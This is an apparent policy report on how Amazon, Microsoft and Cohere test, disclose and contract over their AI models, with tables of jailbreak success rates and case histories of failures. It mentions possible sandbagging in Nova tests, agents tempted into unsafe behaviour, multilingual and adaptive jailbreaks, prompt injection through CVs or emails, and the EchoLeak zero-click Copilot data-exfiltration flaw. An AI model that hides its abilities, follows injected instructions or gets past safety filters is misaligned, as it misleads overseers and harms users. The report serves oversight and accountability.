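Amazon also left some safeguards on during the tests. In one hacking challenge, Nova Premier had worked out how to attack a program, but a content filter stopped it before it wrote the final code. A user who got round the filter might have got further than the test result suggests. METR raised the same concern about the simulated research scenarios, and recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards off in case the model had been hiding its abilities (sandbagging). For Nova 2.0 Lite, METR says it received information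 from Amazon that helped rule out a severe underestimate of the model's abilities.

The results on automated AI research are more reassuring, because the models tested are a long way from replacing a research team. Amazon used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks. METR rescored Nova Premier's attempts at six of them by hand and found that each was either broken or much worse than the reference solution. Nova 2.0 Lite did little better. In one task, it copied part of a small model into a larger one without checking that the sizes matched. In another, it redesigned a model repeatedly but did not train it.

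Amazon also put groups of Nova agents through 100 simulated projects that another AI had designed to tempt them into unsafe behaviour. AI judges flagged 32.2% of the agents running on Nova Premier, nearly double the 17.4% for the older Nova Pro. Amazon attributes the increase to more complex behaviour and says that none of it crossed a threshold. That may be right, but the newer model still did worse on this measure.

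The two evaluations support a limited version of the lower-risk explanation. Amazon's 2025 models were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, though this is less clear for biology than for AI research. But Ergo came out eleven months after the second evaluation, and Amazon describes it as a frontier model, so these results don't show that it is also too weak.

### When Amazon publishes its results

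Amazon's researchers promise to publish safety reports on later Nova models "as they are made generally available". This promise is better than most in the framework because anyone can check it by comparing Amazon's list of released Nova models with its published reports.

Nova 2.0 Lite itself didn't quite meet this standard. By 2 December 2025 Amazon had announced the general availability of Nova Act, a tool for building agents that operate websites and other software. Nova Act runs on a custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite, and Krishna and colleagues say their safety results apply to it too. They published the detailed results in January 2026, so businesses could buy a version of the model for about a month, and perhaps nearly two, before they could read them.

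This probably isn't a lapse, because the framework sets no minimum for what Amazon publishes at launch. Amazon had also published a general technical report on the Nova 2 models in 2025, and even a short safety passage in it could have satisfied the framework.

The wording also leaves two gaps. Amazon has to report only when a model becomes generally available, so it could let selected customers use a powerful model in a preview for months without publishing a report. The promise also covers the Nova family, so it may not cover Ergo, which has a different name. The framework's looser promise still applies if Ergo counts as a frontier model. The timing of a report matters most for a model like Ergo, because Amazon can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded if a later report reveals problems.

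### Microsoft's models of June 2026

Microsoft announced seven in-house models on 2 June, five months before the November set. They included models for reasoning, coding, images, transcription and speech. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), who runs Microsoft AI, said the models would be available through outside services such as OpenRouter as well as Microsoft's own cloud, and that developers would be able to tune the weights themselves for the first time. He also said Microsoft was publishing "in depth safety and technical reports" that day.

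The technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 describes a lot of safety testing. Microsoft AI measured how often the model refused harmful requests and how often it wrongly refused harmless ones. The model did better than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in five of eight categories of harm, with some of the largest gains on weapons. Human testers, mostly working in English, ran more than 2,170 conversations in which they tried to talk the model into breaking its rules. Microsoft's separate AI Red Team and outside contractors did further tests and found, for example, that the model gave answers in Yoruba, Telugu or Khmer that it reliably refused to give in English. Microsoft AI retrained the model to reduce this problem.

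It also tried about 9,500 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The simplest put a harmful request in a misleading template, and the hardest adapt to the model's replies.

| Share of jailbreaks that worked | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Several techniques combined | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
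| Adaptive | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is about as hard to jailbreak as the models behind the famous chatbots, which had the extra help of their providers' filters. On these figures, it looks about as safe as they do. The lower-risk explanation therefore holds only if Microsoft's model is safer in some other way, for example because a successful jailbreak would get less out of it.

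Microsoft AI didn't publish structured tests of the model's dangerous abilities or of how much it helps people to use them, which it says are "out of scope for this release". The tests above measure whether the model refuses, but not how much help a criminal would get when it doesn't, and with adaptive jailbreaks it failed to refuse about a quarter of the time. Microsoft AI's in-house testers also left out tool use, although its *MAI-thinking-1 model card* recommends the model for editing files and running code.

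The technical report's sections on safety evaluation and red-teaming don't mention the Frontier Governance Framework or give the model a risk rating. The model card refers readers to the technical report for safety. Under "Acceptable use policy", Microsoft wrote that the provider "has not supplied this information", although Microsoft is itself the provider.

The omission may be within the rules, since MAI-Thinking-1 may be too small to fall under the laws that decide which new models Microsoft must screen. It has about 35 billion active parameters, and Microsoft AI trained the base model on about 33.6 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. By the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, base training took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, and California's law starts at 10²⁶.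 Later training would add to the total, but it could quite plausibly have stayed below both limits.

If so, Microsoft broke no promise, and the low compute is some evidence of lower risk. But compute is a crude measure, since better methods produce a more capable model with the same compute. An outsider who wants to know whether MAI-Thinking-1 could help someone build a weapon must infer the answer from its compute.

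Letting customers fine-tune a model makes its risk harder to assess. Microsoft's framework says that adding this option could require a new assessment of the model's dangerous abilities. But the rule applies only to models that have already had such an assessment, so letting customers fine-tune a model that never qualified for one wouldn't trigger it.

Microsoft AI also took only eight weeks to go from MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model with no published tests of dangerous abilities, to a specialised hacking tool built on it. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) traces the cybersecurity model back to MAI-Code-1-Flash, a coding model, and from there to MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft was more careful with this release than with MAI-Thinking-1. Customers need special approval and can use the model only inside MDASH, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card*,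 and Microsoft says that it evaluated the model rigorously. These restrictions reduce risk, and a company selling mainly to organisations can impose them more easily than one with hundreds of millions of anonymous users.

Microsoft also did better than Amazon on timing. It published the technical report in June, about ten weeks before it released MAI-Thinking-1 as a public preview. Microsoft AI announced the preview in *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026).

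### Cohere's argument from the workplace

Cohere's case for lower risk depends less on what its models can do than on who uses them. Its framework rates four example harms.

| Harm | Cohere's example | Cause | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | Ordinary use | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Ordinary use | Medium to high | Medium to high |
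| Child sexual abuse material | Asking a writing assistant for abusive stories | Malicious use | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking for code to spread in a cybercrime | Malicious use | Low | High to very high |

Cohere calls these ratings illustrative. Both malicious harms get a low rating because of employers' controls on their staff, which is a sensible but limited argument. An employee who asks the company's writing assistant for malware is using a work account, possibly with a log that the employer can read, and could lose their job, so most people who want malware would look elsewhere.

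But the argument covers only employees. Cohere lists customer support among the uses of its models, and describes customers who use them to answer questions from "external stakeholders". Someone chatting with a telephone company's support assistant has no employer watching and nothing to lose. Cohere also lists among its risks prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a CV or an email. Workplace rules don't stop this, because the employee using the model may be honest.

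The argument also doesn't fit every account holder. Cohere says that many users start building through its API before they move to more advanced arrangements. A developer with an API key may be a bank's engineer or one person at home. For these users, the protection comes from Cohere's own monitoring rather than the customer's. That monitoring may work well, but OpenAI and Anthropic protect their own APIs the same way, so it's no reason to expect a lower risk at Cohere.

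In a private deployment, by contrast, Cohere sees none of the use. It says it works with these customers to make sure they understand that they are responsible for monitoring. The low rating depends on customer controls that Cohere assumes are typical but cannot inspect. Large banks probably have these controls, but a smaller firm that bought the model because it was easy to install may not.

Downloadable weights would remove both protections, because neither Cohere nor an employer could notice what a particular person does with the model. Cohere mentions "public models" that it submits to outside benchmarks and red-teaming exercises.

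Cohere's ratings are most convincing when a large, well-run organisation limits the model to its own staff. They are much less convincing when the same model runs a public help desk or is offered through an API, and Cohere doesn't publish separate ratings for these riskier uses.

### Other companies' models in the cloud

Amazon and Microsoft sell far more AI than they build, so anyone who compares only the models they train will underestimate the abilities their customers can buy.

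Cloud customers also aren't all like the employer Cohere imagines. Suppose one in 10,000 of Bedrock's 300,000 customers opened an account to misuse a model. The proportion is invented, but it would give 30 such customers access to some of the most capable models in the world. A low likelihood of misuse per customer isn't enough to keep risk low when there are many customers and the worst outcomes are severe.

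Hosting probably adds less risk than this suggests, because OpenAI and Anthropic would sell the same models directly if the cloud companies did not, and a determined criminal gains little from a second seller. The cloud companies may even add protection, since a customer has to get past their account checks and monitoring as well as the model's own refusals. But each seller has to detect abuse for itself, so someone OpenAI has banned might try again through Azure or Bedrock.

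Microsoft's framework doesn't cover models it only hosts, and its sections on loss of control and manipulation refer specifically to "first party" development. Microsoft says its broader AI governance programme covers everything it deploys. But that programme doesn't include the framework's published thresholds, so outsiders have much less to hold Microsoft to.

Blame can be hard to assign for a system like MDASH. Microsoft sells it, but its hardest cases go to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the ability most likely to worry a security expert comes from another company's model. If MDASH helped an attacker, the fault might lie with OpenAI's model, with Microsoft's decision to give that model more than 100 agents to work with, or with the customer who ran the system. A reporter looking for a broken promise would probably start with OpenAI, whose promises are better known.

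### Which risks business customers change

Selling to organisations most clearly reduces casual abuse. Contracts and invoices make customers easier to identify than anonymous chatbot users, and employees have more to lose from misuse. Business sales also avoid much of the harm from personal relationships with chatbots, such as lonely users becoming dependent on them, except where a customer builds a companion product. Because consumer chatbots have so many users, these two reductions probably account for a good share of the difference in recorded incidents.

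They do little to prevent discrimination and insecure code, the harms that Cohere itself rates as most likely. Selling to businesses may increase the damage, because the model's output feeds into decisions about other people. If a CV tool misdescribes a job applicant, for example, the applicant didn't choose to use the model and may never learn that one was involved.

They also don't affect risks that arise inside the developer. A thief can steal a company's unreleased weights whoever its customers are, and a model that speeds up dangerous research would do so inside the developer first. METR asked Amazon about this, and Amazon gave it information to help set an upper limit on how long staff might have been using Nova 2.0 Lite before its release. OpenAI's own agents, not a customer, broke into Hugging Face.

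The deployer does the remaining work. Cohere's customers can choose between a "strict" safety setting, which blocks violence, profanity and explicit content, and a more permissive "contextual" one. In a private deployment, they also have to watch for misuse themselves. Microsoft says that companies building on its models will probably have to do further testing and mitigation for risks that depend on where the model is used, such as discrimination. This makes some sense, because a hospital, for example, knows its patients and legal duties better than Microsoft does, but it also has fewer people who know how a language model fails.

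The move also keeps failures off the developer's record. If a deployer chooses the wrong setting or forgets to monitor its staff, the developer has not broken any promise, even if the harm to people is the same.

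## What customers and governments are told in private

A contract settles how a developer and a deployer divide this work, and what the customer can do if the developer's part goes wrong. Amazon's standard cloud contract is public and covers its AI models. Anyone who opens an account accepts the Customer Agreement (AWS, 2026), last updated on 1 June. The Service Terms (AWS, 2026) add rules for particular products, and the May version has a long section on AI. The Responsible AI Policy (AWS, 2025) adds duties for customers who use AI. These documents show only one company's starting terms, since some customers negotiate their own agreements, and Microsoft and Cohere may offer better or worse terms.

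### What Amazon guarantees its customers

Amazon's strongest guarantee covers copyright. If someone sues a customer because output from a Nova model infringed their work, Amazon will defend the customer and pay any final judgment or settlement, with no upper limit. This promise, called an indemnity, does not cover trademark claims or products still in preview. AWS can also refuse to pay if the customer turned off the available filters, caused the problem through its own fine-tuning, or should have known that the output might infringe. AWS added three more services to the indemnity in August, according to *Change record* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

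Amazon guarantees very little about whether a model is accurate or safe. AWS provides its services "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they will be free of errors or harmful components. It will pay a customer at most what that customer paid for the service in the 12 months before the problem, and nothing for lost profits or indirect losses.

If a bank pays Amazon $500,000 a year for AI models and a faulty model costs it $20 million, the bank can recover at most $500,000, even if it proves that Amazon broke the contract. If the bank instead lost a $20 million copyright case over the model's output and had met Amazon's conditions, Amazon would pay all of it. For customers in the European Union, Amazon accepts that these limits don't apply to its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

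Amazon has a reason to treat copyright claims and wrong answers differently. It chose the training data and built the filters, so it can estimate the copyright risk better than its customers can. The damage from a wrong answer depends much more on how the customer uses the model, for example to draft a newsletter or to approve a mortgage. But the same reasoning would support some cover for failures that Amazon is best placed to find, such as a model that readily writes malware for strangers, and the standard terms offer none.

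| | Amazon's part | The customer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright claims over output | Defends the customer and pays, without a cap | Keeps the filters on, keeps records and reports the claim promptly |
| The customer's data | Uses it only to run the service or obey the law, with exceptions for some AI services | Sets up its own security and backups |
| Wrong or harmful output | Gives no warranty | Checks the output and answers for decisions based on it |
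| High-stakes uses such as lending, hiring or medical diagnosis | Has no duty to test | Assesses the risks, tests, and has people oversee the decisions |
| Misuse | May scan for abuse and suspend accounts | Cuts off any user who breaks the rules |
| Keeping the other side informed | Gives notice of discontinued features, worse service guarantees and government demands for data | Answers Amazon's questions about how it uses AI |

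The last row matters most for whether a failure becomes public. Amazon must give 12 months' notice before it drops an important feature and 90 days' notice before it worsens a service guarantee. Neither the general terms nor the AI section requires it to tell customers that a model has failed a safety test, or that another customer has found a dangerous fault. Amazon may well tell them anyway, since it sells reliability, but it wouldn't breach these terms by staying silent.

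Amazon's Responsible AI Policy requires customers to tell AWS, on request, what they intend to use AI for and how they comply with its rules. Customers have no matching right to see Amazon's safety tests.

### Harm to people outside the contract

The general and AI sections of Amazon's Service Terms do not mention the dangerous abilities covered by its safety framework, and the Customer Agreement replaces anything that either side said or wrote beforehand. A customer who chose an Amazon model partly because of that framework would therefore probably struggle to sue Amazon for breaking it.

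Banks and government departments often send suppliers long questionnaires before they buy. Under its standard agreement, AWS isn't bound by additional terms in its replies. If AWS told a bank in a reply that it had tested a model for bias when it hadn't, the bank couldn't simply sue for breach of contract, although it might have a claim for misrepresentation in some countries. A private assurance could therefore be as hard to enforce as a public one, and fewer people would know it existed.

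Some clauses protect outsiders, mostly by restricting the customer. Customers may not use Amazon's AI to harass people, impersonate them without consent, or kill someone with a weapon that no human controls. Amazon can suspend a customer whose use threatens a third party's security. If automatic checks on Bedrock find apparent child sexual abuse material, Amazon may report it to the authorities. Customers shouldn't use the AI services in hazardous environments or critical systems where a failure could cause death or serious injury, and are responsible for any liability if they do.

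The contract gives no rights to outsiders, including people harmed by a customer's use of AI, except those who benefit from the indemnities. Suppose a bank uses a Nova model to help decide on loans, and a rejected applicant sues both the bank and Amazon for discrimination. The bank would have to defend Amazon and cover its losses, unless the bank is in the EU and Amazon was grossly negligent. The applicant could still sue Amazon under ordinary law, but would first have to find out that it was involved.

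Amazon's contract rules for Rekognition, its image recognition service, include duties to the public. If police use its face comparison feature to identify someone in a criminal investigation, a trained person must examine the evidence independently before taking any action that affects that person's civil liberties. Police forces must also publish a description of how they use facial recognition and what safeguards they have. AWS has gone further and suspended police use of the feature in criminal investigations, except to help find missing people. Amazon could also require deployers to tell job applicants when a model has summarised their CVs, but the AI terms contain no such general rule.

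### What customers may test and publish

The Customer Agreement also bars customers from communicating publicly about their use of Amazon's services. Read literally, this clause would prohibit a hospital from posting a warning about a Nova model's mistakes. A careful lawyer would probably advise the hospital to write to Amazon instead of the newspapers, even though Amazon may never have used the clause this way and would look bad suing a hospital over a safety warning.

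The AWS Service Terms, which override the Customer Agreement where the two conflict, let customers publish tests of Amazon's services if they include everything someone else would need to repeat the test. This is a good rule for accuracy benchmarks because it makes false claims easier to expose. But for a test of whether a model helps people write malware, it could require publishing the prompts that worked, which a responsible researcher would refuse to do.

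Customers who try a product in preview are much less free to discuss it. AWS treats their observations, and even the product's existence, as its confidential information. Amazon can also wait until general availability to publish its safety reports, so the public may hear nothing from Amazon or its customers about a preview model's safety.

Amazon also forbids customers to circumvent safety filters on purpose, extract a model's parameters or reproduce its training data. These rules are sensible protection against theft and abuse, but they also forbid what a researcher has to do to check for jailbreaks or for personal data that a model has memorised. Amazon says it runs bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, and supports academic security research, so researchers do have authorised ways to look, but on terms that Amazon sets.

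A customer in a dispute with Amazon may also have to keep it quiet. The Customer Agreement sends most disputes with Amazon's American, Canadian, South Korean, Singaporean and Indonesian companies to arbitration, outside the courts. In Brazil, Australia, New Zealand, Malaysia, India, Turkey, Taiwan and Mexico, both sides must also keep the arbitration's existence secret. A bank in São Paulo could win a case about a dangerous model and have no right under the contract to tell anyone. Customers in the EU can go to court under the standard terms, so journalists have at least some chance of hearing about a case.

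### What auditors check

Business customers rarely have the time or skill to inspect a supplier, so they ask for an auditor's opinion, most often under SOC 2 or ISO 42001.

A SOC 2 report comes from an independent accountant who examines how a company protects its systems and its customers' data. The accountant always checks security and may also check availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether systems process data correctly. A Type I report covers the design of the company's controls on a particular date, while a Type II report covers whether they worked over several months, which makes it much better evidence. Companies usually give the full report only to customers and serious buyers who agree to keep it confidential.

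Cohere says it aligns its security programme to SOC 2 Type II. A company can align itself with a standard without passing an audit, so a buyer should still ask for the audit report. Cohere also runs an online Trust Center with information about its security and compliance.

ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors check whether the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. Microsoft holds this certification for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, according to its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026). Companies advertise these certificates, but the certificates don't list any weaknesses the auditors found.

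Both kinds of audit probably reduce some risks. A firm that must prove every year that former employees lose access to its systems is less likely to let someone steal a model. An ISO 42001 auditor might also notice that a company had skipped a safety test its own procedures require. But the finding would go into a report for the company, and the public would see at most whether the company kept its certificate.

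Neither audit measures whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A company could pass both with a dangerous model as long as it guarded the model well and filled in its risk assessments. AI companies also seem to do less internal auditing of safety decisions than older industries do. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies with safety frameworks 0% for involving internal auditors.

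### A failure on a bank's own servers

Private deployment makes failures much harder to see from outside. In an invented example, a bank runs a Cohere model on its own servers to summarise loan applications for its staff. After an upgrade, the model starts leaving out income from second jobs when the payslips are in Polish. Over six months, the bank refuses 300 people who should have got loans.

Cohere would see none of this, and the bank is responsible for monitoring. So what happens next depends on what people at the bank notice and whom they tell.

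| Who | What they can see | Whom they might tell |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | A refusal letter, perhaps with a reason | The bank, or an ombudsman, without knowing that a model was involved |
| The loan officer | The summary, and the payslips if they open the file | A manager |
| The bank's technical staff | Every summary, if the bank keeps logs | The bank's risk department, and perhaps Cohere |
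| Cohere | Only what the bank reports | Other customers, if it chooses |
| Other banks with the same model | Their own cases | Their own managers |
| A journalist | Nothing, unless someone leaks or sues | The public |

If a loan officer eventually opens a file, notices the missing income and tells the bank's technical team, the team could work around the problem in an afternoon by having the model list every payslip. Once the workaround succeeds, the team has little reason to contact Cohere, and the bank's lawyers may prefer not to put the mistake in writing to an outside company. The bank may have to report the mistake to its regulator or compensate the applicants, but it could do either without mentioning Cohere.

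If the bank does tell Cohere, the next version of the model may improve for everyone. Cohere promises to update its containers, the software packages in which it ships its models, when customers find security vulnerabilities, but a missing payslip isn't a security vulnerability in the usual sense. The framework also contains no promise to warn other customers when one reports a failure, so another bank could go on refusing Polish speakers until it installed an update.

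A fault in a Cohere model's Polish output at a bank would clearly be an incident, but only Cohere would know whether it was also a lapse. Cohere publicly says that it tests its models' output in the languages in which its customers do business. It kept that promise if it tested Polish and missed the fault, but broke it if the bank had told Cohere that it works in Polish and Cohere never tested the language. Even a journalist with all the bank's records couldn't tell which had happened.

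Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is a 50% chance that the bank notices a fault, a 50% chance that it then tells anyone outside, and a 10% chance that the news then reaches the public. Only 2.5% of such faults, or one in 40, would become public. Users of a consumer chatbot see the faulty answers themselves. If 300 of them each had a 1% chance of posting a complaint, there would be about a 95% chance of at least one complaint.

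A cloud service wouldn't necessarily do much better. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) confirms that Bedrock neither stores nor reviews customers' prompts and answers. Bedrock's automatic checks look for harmful content such as child abuse material, and would not flag a loan summary with a line missing. Visibility also varies between products in the same cloud. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS agree that Anthropic will process their data outside AWS, so the model's developer handles the traffic itself.

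Privacy is a good reason for some of this. The bank's customers don't want Cohere's engineers reading their payslips, and a government department may have a legal duty to keep its data on its own machines. But Cohere could learn about failures without seeing the data. It could ask customers to report serious faults in general terms, then warn its other customers and publish a list without names. It already has a policy for outsiders who report security flaws and says it studies customer feedback, but its framework doesn't mention a public record of what it learns.

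### What governments learn

Governments can demand, or persuade companies to offer, much more than a journalist can get. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for national security risks. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has also renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

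CAISI's tests could be better than any the companies publish. Developers often give CAISI models with some or all of the safeguards removed. This avoids the weakness in Amazon's own hacking tests, where a filter stopped Nova Premier before it could finish an attack. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow work in classified settings. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST published no results with the announcement and didn't promise to publish any.

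Of the three enterprise developers, only Microsoft has one of these agreements. The other four companies with agreements all make famous chatbots, so focusing on business customers doesn't seem to bring extra government testing. Amazon lists CAISI among the bodies it works with, and Cohere says NIST may take part in its red-teaming exercises, but neither is an agreement to hand over new models before release.

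Microsoft's agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is mostly about research. They will develop ways to evaluate dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, and will study how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations, according to UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* mentions tests of Microsoft's own frontier models as part of the work with both institutes. Microsoft doesn't commit to submitting every model. As for publishing results, it promises only that "we will share what we learn", without giving a date or mentioning individual models.

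Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1 four weeks after these announcements, without publishing structured tests of its dangerous abilities. CAISI may have done such tests, and Microsoft may have fixed any problems CAISI found. It may also be that nobody tested the model for these abilities. The public can't tell from the announcements which of these happened.

Governments have good reason to keep some results secret, because a detailed account of a model's answers about nerve agents could help someone make one. But they could publish the name of each model tested, the date, and whether the developer fixed any serious problems before release. This would reveal little to an attacker and let outsiders check whether companies were using the agreements.

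Amazon has reported on its risk management through a scheme that the OECD runs for the G7 governments. Its October 2025 report is public, so here the public sees as much as the governments do. The report covers the Nova models and often refers readers to Amazon's safety framework or its evaluation of Nova Premier. When asked whether it reports information about incidents publicly, Amazon described "a structured approach" that balances transparency with security, but did not answer yes or no. It said that enterprise customers get more detailed information about its risk management through direct communications and support.

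Laws have begun to require some disclosure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can sign an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models used only internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A $1 million fine is small for Amazon or Microsoft, so the embarrassment would probably hurt them more.

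| Channel | Which of the three it covers | What the government gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreement | Microsoft | Tests of models before and after release | An announcement, with no promise of results |
| UK partnership | Microsoft | Joint research on tests and safeguards | A general promise to share lessons |
| OECD report | Amazon | The company's written answers | The same answers |
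| EU code of practice | Any that signs and has a model with systemic risk | The safety framework | Whatever the company publishes itself |
| California's SB 53 | Any that counts as a large frontier developer | The power to impose fines | The safety framework |

Mid-sized models, which enterprise developers often build, could easily fall under the European rules but not California's. For example, a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters might be trained on as much text as MAI-Thinking-1. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, its base training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is twice the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and a fifth of the threshold in California's law. The developer could have to give its framework to a regulator in Brussels, but no California law would require it to publish one.

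Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere have all published frameworks anyway, so for now the laws matter to them mainly because regulators may enforce them.

### Whether private assurance replaces public promises

The replacement argument is that enterprise developers say little in public because they can reassure their customers privately. If so, we would expect companies with many business customers to promise less in public. OpenAI and Anthropic are counterexamples, since both sell to large businesses and have the two highest-scoring frameworks of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues graded. Amazon is another, because it has published thresholds for weapons, hacking and automated research that its standard AI terms don't include.

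Cohere fits the argument much better. Its framework scored the lowest of the twelve and has no capability thresholds. But customers may set their own tests before launching a product, and Cohere privately helps them meet "any such additional thresholds". It will also run extra evaluations with a customer on request. Cohere argues that whether a model's risk is acceptable depends on the customer's circumstances. A bank may therefore know a good deal about how a Cohere model behaves that the public doesn't.

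Even at Cohere, private tests could add to the public promises without replacing them. A bank that insists on a discrimination test gets it on top of Cohere's published evaluations. Cohere also might not publish a longer framework if its customers stopped asking for private tests. It says it has no thresholds because it thinks the research on severe risks is immature, a reason that would apply equally if it had no private customers.

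Large customers probably do demand more than the public in some areas. A bank can refuse to sign until a supplier shows it a SOC 2 report, and can threaten to leave if the answers are bad. People who read a safety framework on the web can't apply that pressure. A firm that risks losing a big account has a strong incentive to protect data, keep its service running and avoid embarrassing errors, which supports the lower-risk explanation for those problems.

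Customers have much less reason to ask about the worst risks. If a criminal uses a model to make a weapon, a bank that bought the same model to summarise loan files will probably never hear from the victims. The bank gains little by paying for a test of the model's knowledge of pathogens, and its lawyers would rather spend their time on data leaks and discrimination claims. So a developer that relies more on its customers to hold it to account will do more to fix the problems that hurt them, and will feel less pressure to prevent catastrophic misuse.

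Governments are the private audience most likely to care about those risks, because they are also responsible for people who aren't the developer's customers. The American agreement with Microsoft is therefore the strongest example of private scrutiny that could do more than a public promise. But governments are also customers, and Canada is an investor in Cohere. It would lose money if Cohere's reputation suffered, which gives it some reason to deal with a failure quietly.

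Only some customers can get private assurance. A hospital trust or a national bank may negotiate its own contract, see audit reports and commission extra tests. A small firm that clicks "I Accept" on Amazon's standard agreement has almost no bargaining power and has to rely mostly on what Amazon publishes about severe risks.

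## How failures in business AI products have come to light

Some failures at Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere have still become public, and how they came out suggests which kinds stay hidden. Two cases concern safety checks at Microsoft, where researchers admit to skipping one and the company denies skipping the other. The rest are mostly security flaws, which the software industry has an established process for disclosing.

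### Missing safety checks at Microsoft

On 15 April 2024 Microsoft researchers in Beijing released WizardLM-2, a family of language models that anyone could download. Microsoft deleted the models a few hours later. The team apologised publicly the next day, saying it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or hateful text. It wrote that it hadn't released a model for months and didn't know the new release process well. Android Authority reprinted the apology and credited The Information, a technology news site, with breaking the story.

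Several people had downloaded the models and uploaded copies elsewhere before Microsoft deleted them, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft declined to comment to the site.

Whether this was a lapse depends on what Microsoft had promised in public. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) quotes a press report in which an employee said Microsoft's rules required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication. But Microsoft's public description of the board covers only models that reach certain capability thresholds.

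The White House commitments probably didn't apply either, because they cover only models more powerful than those on the market in July 2023. Microsoft's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024) describes the team's largest model only as "highly competitive" with the leading proprietary ones. The Seoul commitments came a month after the release. So Microsoft broke its own rule but probably no public promise, and a strict list of broken promises could leave the case out.

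The public learned about the missing test partly because Microsoft had published the weights. If Microsoft had offered WizardLM-2 only through Azure, it could have withdrawn the model, run the test and restored the model a week later. Customers might have noticed that the model was missing but would have had no particular reason to suspect a missed safety check.

Microsoft tested a chatbot in its Bing search engine with users in India in late 2022. By late November, some of them were complaining on Microsoft's own forum about its behaviour, more than two months before the chatbot launched in the West, according to Futurism. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to the posts after the launch, and a Microsoft spokesperson later seemed to confirm the tests. Microsoft hadn't initially revealed the tests, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue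 chatbot Sydney*.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned from OpenAI, said colleagues had told him that Microsoft tested the chatbot in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies ran jointly. Some OpenAI employees believed that the chatbot contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't released at the time. Kokotajlo said that when the board found out, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

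Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this at the time, saying that the Indian tests used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 product in early 2023. Both accounts come from a New York Times story that the NZ Herald republished.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, also says Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. This is only modest support, because Hagey relied on insiders who may also have been Kokotajlo's sources. The allegation is plausible, but nobody has published a document that would settle it.

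Even if the claim is true, it may not count as a lapse. The tests took place before the White House commitments, so it would count as one only if Microsoft had already told the public that the board reviewed its models. Microsoft says it set up the board's processes in 2021, but that doesn't show it had announced them.

### How companies disclose security flaws

When a stranger finds a hole in a company's software, both sides usually know what to do next.

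1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company.
2. The company reproduces it, rates how serious it is and writes a fix.
3. The two sides agree on a date after which the finder may publish.
4. The company releases the fix and often publishes an advisory that thanks the finder.
5. If the flaw qualifies, it gets a CVE number (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which identifies it in a public catalogue, usually with a severity score out of 10.

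If the company is slow to respond, whoever found the flaw can go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center, which works with the US government's cybersecurity agency.

Microsoft's handling of a flaw called EchoLeak shows this routine working well. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works with a company's emails and files, without any employee clicking anything. They told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its report on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

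Microsoft rated the flaw critical and thanked the researchers. It told customers they didn't need to do anything because it had already fixed the problem on its side, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The flaw is still publicly listed, with a severity score of 9.3, in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*.

For about four months, Microsoft knew about a serious security flaw in a product its customers were using, without the public knowing. An earlier public warning would have alerted criminals to the flaw before it was fixed.

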